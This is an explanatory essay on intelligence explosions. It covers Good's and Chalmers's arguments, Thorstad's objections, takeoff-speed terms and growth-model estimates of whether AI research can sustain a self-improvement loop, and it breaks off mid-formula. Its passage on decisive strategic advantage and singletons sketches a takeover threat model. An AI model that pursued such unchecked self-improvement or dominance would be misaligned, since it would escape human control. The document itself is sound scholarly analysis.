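# Intelligence explosions: whether they are possible, how fast they would unfold, and whether humans could keep pace

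## Two questions: can it happen, and how fast?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, large increase in machine capability that happens because AI systems improve their successors. The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed the idea in 1965. For decades, mostly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists discussed it. It is now a practical concern for AI companies, whose systems write most of their code and do a growing share of their research.

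Arguments about intelligence explosions often involve two separate questions. One is whether machines that improve machines could far surpass human ability, and the other is how long that would take. A person can be confident that it is possible and have no idea how fast it would happen, and much of what people fear or hope from advanced AI depends on the speed.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

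Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often omit.

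Good also thought that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. That forecast was about when the explosion would start, and the famous passage gives no figure for how long it would last.

### The loop

Good had in mind a repeating process. As Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the one before at intellectual work, including AI research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though the name is slightly misleading, since a system may build an entirely new successor instead of modifying itself. Salvaggio (2026), in a sceptical essay titled *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in the phrase is.

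Writers also differ on how much of the work the AI must do before the term applies. Ord uses it for everything from projects in which humans do almost all the work to projects in which they do none. His usage covers loops that explode, that only multiply the speed of progress, or that quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Ord's broad sense is more useful because it leaves open how much the loop speeds up progress.

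A feedback loop of this kind often has very little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working hours, searching the web. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a change for anyone to notice. If Google's products instead shaped nearly everything its employees did, and all those products got 10% better at once, the employees might become close to 10% more productive, and the loop would start to matter. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

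*Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, makes a related distinction. In "weak recursion", a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball knows of no historical example of strong recursion. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in the AI companies, but almost none of strong recursion.

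Some industry leaders talk as if an intelligence explosion were already under way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a loose term for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. The article also reported that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

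### Possible does not mean fast

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) use numbers to separate the two questions. They consider a rise from human-level AI to something 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent, though they admit that nobody has a precise measure of intelligence that extends so far. They compare a first system that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months.

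A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings. If the doubling time never changed, the slower system would need fifty years and the faster one twenty months. Yet Loosemore and Goertzel think a fairly minor difference in the underlying process could produce this gap. The slower system might need a very expensive supercomputer and have cautious owners, while the faster one might run open-source software on ordinary hardware.

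Real doublings would hardly keep such regular time. Still, whether there are ten doublings to be had is one question, and how long each takes is another. Arguments for the possibility, of which the philosopher David Chalmers gave one of the best known, can succeed and leave the schedule open. The schedule depends heavily on what Ord calls the generation time, the calendar time needed to go once around the loop. Crossing the two questions gives four outcomes:

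| | The rise takes months | The rise takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Machines go far beyond human ability | An explosion that may be over before laws, companies or rivals have adjusted | An explosion that people live through and can adjust to, although machines still end up far ahead |
| Progress levels off before that | A burst that fizzles out but may overwhelm institutions all the same | A powerful technology that spreads in the ordinary way |

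In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as OpenAI's chief scientist. Loosemore and Goertzel would call even a century-long climb "an explosion of sorts", because intelligences that create greater intelligences would be something new in the world. Their broader definition is better for studying how fast an explosion would unfold, because the narrower one fixes the speed in advance. Under the broader definition, "rapid" means only rapid compared with the progress that human researchers could have made alone.

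Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) presents a gradual transition, spread across society, as more likely than a sudden one. Even then, it predicts that humans will eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of machine thinking and will have to hand over control.

A burst of progress that stalls is easier to overlook. Suppose AI research ran at ten times its normal speed for three months, then stalled before machines were superhuman across the board, perhaps because good ideas ran out or there were too few chips to test new ones. Most people would say there had been no explosion. But courts, schools and security teams would still have to absorb two and a half years of ordinary progress that had arrived in three months.

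Anthropic similarly claims that major changes would follow even if AI capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level. It cites, among other evidence, Mythos Preview, a model that found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security programme. After that, the hard part of cyber defence was patching them fast enough. This is a company's account of its own product, and one model release is not a self-improvement loop that ran and then stopped. It still gives a fair idea of how a single jump in capabilities can outpace the people who have to deal with it.

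### An old disagreement

Loosemore and Goertzel quote the futurist Anders Sandberg's account of the 2011 Winter Intelligence workshop, a meeting about intelligence explosions. Sandberg was struck by how confident some participants were about speed. Some expected the process to be fast compared with the time societies need to adapt, so that one winner would take all. Others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. The disagreement Sandberg describes is about the pace of an explosion, and therefore how many parties would still matter at the end, rather than whether one can happen.

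Sandberg then asked the members of an email list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested candidates including economic growth, experimental data collection, hardware supply and the time signals take to travel at the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their essay in reply, but they set out to refute "the case against the viability of an intelligence explosion", which concerns whether an explosion can happen rather than how fast it would unfold. A bottleneck can make an explosion ten times longer without preventing it, so showing that nothing on the list rules out an explosion does not show that it would be short.

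### How long is "fast"?

Much of the vocabulary for discussing the speed of an intelligence explosion comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Bostrom calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The speed matters because governments would have time to act during a slow takeoff but little or none during a fast one.

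Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds his case unconvincing. It grants that people may well put more effort into AI as it nears the human level, but this falls far short of showing that one project would contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. Plenty of projects attract extra money and talent without this happening.

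The bands are coarse. A takeoff of three weeks falls between "fast" and "moderate", and one of a few months counts as moderate, although most governments would find it alarmingly quick. Authors also start timing at different points. Bostrom starts when a machine reaches the human level. Loosemore and Goertzel start when an AI good enough to do AI research begins working at a laboratory, which may be later. In their definition, Chan and colleagues compare the rate of progress with the rate that would otherwise have held, rather than timing a transition. Two forecasters who both predict "a two-year takeoff" may therefore be timing different periods.

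Another common pair of terms is "hard" and "soft" takeoff. In a hard takeoff, as the Center on Long-Term Risk essay explains, a single computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own. In a soft takeoff, AI transforms society as a whole, and the change is more distributed and continuous. These terms combine speed with the number of parties involved. The two may well go together, but that needs its own evidence, so it is safer to use "fast" and "slow" only for calendar time.

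### Three clocks

Even in calendar time, a takeoff is fast or slow only beside something else that also takes time. Three comparisons matter most.

Response time is the calendar time that people or institutions need to notice a change, decide what to do and carry it out. Some of it will not shrink, however capable AI becomes. Anthropic's examples are elections, which cannot come sooner than a constitution allows, and the effects of taking a drug for decades, which take decades to observe. Ord adds that bigger jumps from one model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

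Faster progress also makes a rival developer's lag, the time by which it trails the leader, matter more. Chan and colleagues sketch a case in which progress comes to run at ten times today's pace, so that a year's worth takes about five weeks. A rival three months behind would then trail by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. That gap might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals if it chose to. A leader that used this advantage to the full could become a singleton, a single agent or body that makes the world's highest-level decisions and faces no effective rival. This is roughly the winner-take-all outcome that some of Sandberg's colleagues expected.

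Whether people could keep up by improving themselves depends on how fast human enhancement can happen. The most radical proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Other proposals would use biotechnology to raise human intelligence, or a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Some of these routes are inherently slow. Bostrom observes, for example, that genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up.

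The same takeoff can be slow by one of these measures and fast by another. Suppose it lasts two years. A rival a few months behind the leader could be well into its own takeoff before the leader finished. For diplomats, two years would be a short time, since past systems for verifying arms control treaties took decades to build, as Anthropic notes. Even a child born on the first day with every advantage genetics could offer would be only two years old when the takeoff ended.

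## The argument that an explosion is possible, and the objections

Good wrote in a single sentence that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than its makers could. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides this step into numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Three premises

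Chalmers uses three labels. AI means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

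"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose readings to make the premises easier to accept.

Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or machine, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban, or a machine that isn't motivated to build its own replacement. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that somebody does not want the next system to exist. The condition does not make the argument trivial, because lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, so the argument would be wrong if nobody could build AI++.

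Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, so a detailed enough computer model of one would behave like it and count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because intelligence may have required a long series of unlikely events. People would find that it had evolved on their planet however unlikely that was, since planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to notice. Chalmers later gave this argument a secondary role. The debate now depends little on the first premise. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, which looks cautious today. The philosopher David Thorstad, the argument's most thorough critic, grants for the sake of discussion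 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that machines may approach human intelligence.

The second premise depends on how people make AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Learning algorithms are extendible, since their designers can usually improve both the algorithm and the training. An opponent of the premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be the highest level possible, or that people are ingenious enough to build AI at the human level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither very plausible but does not rule them out.

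The third premise uses Good's idea. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. It is also a better designer, so it builds a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor does the same. With enough such steps, the machines can reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument's most important assumption is implicit in the words "at least 10% more intelligent again". Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence yields at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The table compares two series that start at 100, one in which the thesis holds and one in which each gain is half the previous one.

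| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 |
| 4 | 146 | 120 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121 |

In the right-hand column, machines go on designing better machines forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point. A slower decline in the gains would also prevent an explosion. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

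Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and for as many generations as the explosion takes. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is no guide to the fiftieth generation. He also objects that the comparison substitutes design ability for intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and designed no computers, and that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was hardly small. These criticisms are fair, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

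The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller steps converge on a limit, as they do in the right-hand column. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions require every step to have at least a fixed minimum size. They do, but the dispute is about whether real machines would take steps that large. Chalmers calls the thesis "the key issue" and admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries he was answering had focused on the thesis.

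A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody that shows how much the argument depends on it. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can do. Designing AI may well differ on both counts, but whether it does is an empirical question that Good's reasoning alone cannot settle.

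### What hominid evolution suggests

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, looks for such facts in human evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much better a system gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself, which he calls the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

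In the case Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", returns rise only with the logarithm of the effort. A thousand units of thinking might then produce about seven units of improvement, and trying again with those seven added to the thousand would produce almost nothing more. Yudkowsky thinks human ancestry is evidence against this. If every gain in brainpower had been far harder to find than the last, natural selection should have taken much longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, perhaps ten times as long, but it did not. Since then people have invented farming, science and computers, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

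Yudkowsky calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. It compares two stretches of one lineage, both ending at or below the human level, so Thorstad's objection to the Turing example, that returns may diminish at higher levels, applies here too. The lineage may also have been lucky, which is again hard to rule out because only a lineage that reached *Homo sapiens* contains anyone to study the fossils. Natural selection also works blindly over vast stretches of time, and what was easy for it may be hard for an engineer. Even so, human ancestry is some evidence against a steep, general rise in the difficulty of increasing intelligence.

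### Sandberg's seven bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel assume that a human-level AI exists and understands its own design. They then consider whether any of the limiting factors on Sandberg's list would stop it from improving.

They expect two of the factors, economic growth and the availability of investment, to stop mattering once somebody has a working prototype, because companies would want one and no government would want to come second. They compare the likely response to the Apollo programme, but think hardware could slow the start. If the first AI needed a world-class supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of those machines within a couple of years, but not a million, so few copies of the AI could do research. This limit would ease as hardware got cheaper.

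One objection is that AI software may be too complex to improve. They reply that a machine could connect directly to programming and checking tools in ways that a human brain cannot, and that if this failed, it could keep the same software and move to faster chips. Another objection is that bandwidth and the speed of light would limit an AI's speed. They reply that neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, so an electronic system of similar design could run perhaps a thousand times faster before internal communication became the main constraint.

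Three of Loosemore and Goertzel's seven answers therefore rely on running the same mind faster. They can rely on speed because they count a thousandfold speedup as an explosion. Chalmers holds that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, though he allows that a being that could do the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second would come close to AI++. If chips stop getting faster, all three answers become weaker.

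Loosemore and Goertzel are least sure about experiments. Some, such as growing a silicon crystal, can't be hurried, and adding researchers may not help. But they observe that laboratories complain about scientists being scarce and expensive, not about nature being too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent and its experimental speed at the same time, so more and better minds should find quicker experiments. This is a good reason to think experiments could be sped up somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much.

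Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates research in which every test takes a fixed time and intelligence affects only the choice of which hypothesis to test. One system picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and otherwise both choose at random. The better system can be at most nine times as fast. When each test took a hundred times as long, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. This minimum time follows from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, which Loosemore and Goertzel deny. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is purely digital.

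### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will quickly grow, at an accelerating rate, to orders of magnitude above the human level, though he does not argue that an explosion is physically impossible. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years. Doubling every two years would take twenty, which Thorstad thinks is still often too slow for what advocates have in mind. He argues that such a strong claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model extended the population growth of its day and predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but demographers now expect a plateau at around 11 billion.

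In *Rebooting the singularity*, a direct response to recent sceptics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find has the most data behind it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that handing the work to machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

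He uses the chip figures against Bostrom as well. In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving. If effort rises in step with a machine's intelligence while difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that difficulty falls as the machine improves. He bases this assumption on computing power having doubled every eighteen months under what he takes to be roughly constant effort. But the industry kept up that pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

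The best reply comes from the same history. Chips kept improving for four decades because the industry added effort about as fast as ideas got harder to find. In an AI loop, the research produces more and better researchers, so effort could grow without hiring more people. Diminishing returns would then stop the loop only if ideas got harder to find faster than effort grew.

People disagree about whether copies of an AI would add up like extra staff. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini argued that clones of one excellent engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker candidates. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by such clones would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. Both are probably right over some range, with a few copies worth a few engineers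 but the millionth worth much less than the first.

Thorstad also doubts an explosion because of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Building mines, power stations and chip factories takes time, and one slow step can hold up the rest. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system would look for a way around the slow step. Sometimes it would find one, such as an algorithm that makes the step unnecessary. Where it did not, research at ten times its usual speed would still be a very large change.

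The objection from physical limits is harder to dispute. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they give off heat that engineers have to remove, and the factories that make them cost billions. Growth must stop somewhere, but Chalmers's conclusion is blocked only if it stops not far above the human level. He sees no reason why evolution should have brought the brain close to physical limits. Software can also improve without smaller transistors.

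Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If the same is true of intelligence, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

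Part of this gap comes from the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead makes a player roughly a ten-to-one favourite at any level of skill, so steady gains in points keep multiplying the odds. Exam scores, by contrast, cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores rise. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, nevertheless takes shrinking gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a sign of diminishing returns. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while research spending soared. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Advocates therefore still need to meet Thorstad's challenge to name a measure and show that it goes together with the ability to design better AI.

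### If intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics doubt that intelligence is something that can be measured. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, which presupposes a common scale. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in what it measures would still matter.

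He gives a better answer by dropping the word "intelligence" and asking how much of any ability G a system can give to the systems it builds. Suppose people can build a machine that exceeds them in G, and suppose that whenever G rises by some factor, the highest G that a system can build into a successor rises by at least the same factor. Then G explodes unless a defeater prevents it, whatever intelligence is. For example, if G is ability at AI research and the first machine is 10% better than people, G again rises a hundredfold in 49 generations.

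The loop therefore survives, but a machine that is better at AI research is no longer automatically better at everything else. The argument extends to other abilities, such as persuasion, warfare or wise judgement, only if each is linked to research ability. Chalmers expects many such links, partly because a superb researcher could build systems with abilities that it lacks itself, but he regards their extent as an open question. A machine could be far better than people at designing AI and still be poor at diplomacy, at least until it or somebody else set out to build a system that was good at it.

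Research ability also combines several skills, including writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting results and dropping bad ideas, and a machine may improve quickly at one while lagging in another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change to one component need not improve a system's research ability in general, and that a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself show that there is a sustained loop. Still, this version of the argument is easier to test than one about intelligence in the abstract, because people can check whether research is going faster and how much of the speedup carries over to the next system.

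### Possibility under conditions

The argument concludes that machine research ability would end up far above the human level if three conditions hold: people can build a machine that is better than they are at AI research, each gain carries over to the next generation in at least the same proportion for some dozens of generations, and nothing and nobody stops the process. Other abilities would rise too, to the extent that they depend on research ability. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that gains would carry over for so long, but none of them shows that progress must stall just above the human level. On present evidence, an explosion is possible, but the argument alone does not show that it is probable.

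The argument also doesn't show how long an explosion would take, because its steps are generations rather than years. Chalmers gets his "soon after" from an extra premise, that machines above the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. In 1996 Yudkowsky reached a much faster schedule by assuming that computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after six months, and so on, which leads to infinite speed within four years. The four-year limit comes entirely from the assumption that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

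The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, illustrates the same point with real numbers. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because the reaction couldn't grow without a small share of neutrons that came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

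## Whether AI research pays back enough to sustain the loop

In 1995, Charles Jones published an equation that relates economic growth to research effort and to how quickly ideas get harder to find. It can explain why growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. In his approach, known as semi-endogenous growth theory, research produces growth, but growth continues only if the research workforce keeps expanding. When AI replaces the human workforce in the equation, whether the loop speeds up depends on whether a single number is above or below 1.

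### From Jones's equation to r

As Ord writes it, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's theory, A is the technology of a whole economy. For AI, A is efficiency, so when it doubles, the same chips do twice as much work of the same quality. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ is at most 1 and captures the loss from parallel work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is greater than 0 and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

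growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If L stays constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. With β at 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. A human research team of fixed size therefore can't sustain even a constant percentage growth rate, which is the effect Thorstad's fishing pond analogy describes.

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is then C, the compute that runs the AI researchers, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = C·A. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

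dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Higher efficiency still makes the next idea harder to find, but it now also supplies more researchers. Dividing by A again shows the balance between the two:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion, C is fixed, so only A can change the growth rate. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, which makes the exponent 1+λ−β greater than 1, and slows down if λ is smaller. Because β is positive, λ is larger than β exactly when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

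| λ | β | r = λ/β | Exponent 1+λ−β | Growth rate after A rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 26% higher |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 12% higher |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 29% lower |

Ord uses r for the exponent itself rather than for λ/β. The two versions cross 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. Ord's r = 0 means that efficiency grows linearly, while λ/β = 0 means that extra research achieves nothing.

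If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is because the growth rate of A stays steady only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. For example, if effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2, and each doubling of cumulative research brings two doublings of efficiency. People can estimate r this way from the history of human research, before the loop exists.

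*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then eighteen), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. This corresponds to an r of about 0.63. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and the total stays under eight months however many doublings follow.

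Even a fizzle can bring large gains. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold within a year. An explosion cannot last forever, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do.

One weakness of the whole approach is that it describes AI researchers becoming cheaper and more numerous but not smarter. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

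### Estimates of r

Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
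| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%. They give most weight to image recognition, the field closest to frontier AI, but even that figure covers the cost of training a system, whereas the loop depends on the cost of running one.

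They then adjust for what these figures omit. Combining better training methods with other improvements, such as software that lets a model use tools, might double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures do not capture, might double it again. Their best guess after these adjustments is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers' supply of chips was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth.

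The cut and the two upward adjustments are all judgements. The cut matters more than any of the measurements because it shifts the range from entirely above 1 to spanning 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, which is about as strong a conclusion as such a range can support.

Later estimates are a little higher. Chan and colleagues cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The whole range is above 1, but it reflects only the uncertainty within one method and one dataset.

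### The case for experiments

Both growth rates used to calculate r are hard to measure. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the shortcut connections between layers, which came from image recognition, and counting staff at AI companies leaves out university researchers. If research outside the companies has grown more slowly than research inside them, total effort has grown more slowly than company staff, and the true r is higher.

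Efficiency is worse. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect published estimates of how fast AI algorithms have been improving, and they run from 1.5 times a year to 10 times. The estimates don't all cover the same thing, since some concern only the first stage of training and others the whole process. If research inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the choice of estimate decides the answer:

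| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, frontier models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | Whole process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Whole process | 2.1 |

Even with better data, it would be uncertain whether Jones's equation applies to an intelligence explosion. The equation describes economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion might multiply the research workforce a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has observed research under those conditions. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon, but real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

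Some researchers therefore want experiments instead of more statistics on old papers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign their teams different amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Other trials could change the algorithm while keeping the training data fixed, to measure how much of the apparent improvement in software comes from better data, or check whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones.

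The last of these needs a full-sized training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. Trials on today's teams also can't show what a million AI researchers would do. But random assignment can isolate the effect of extra compute, which historical data can't, because the companies that bought more chips also hired more people and trained bigger models.

### When research also needs chips

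The derivation of r treats labour as the only thing research needs. AI researchers also need chips on which to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the number of chips stays fixed. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace testing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and a standard formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

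F = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, which replaces L in Jones's equation. E is the compute available for experiments, and γ is its weight relative to labour.

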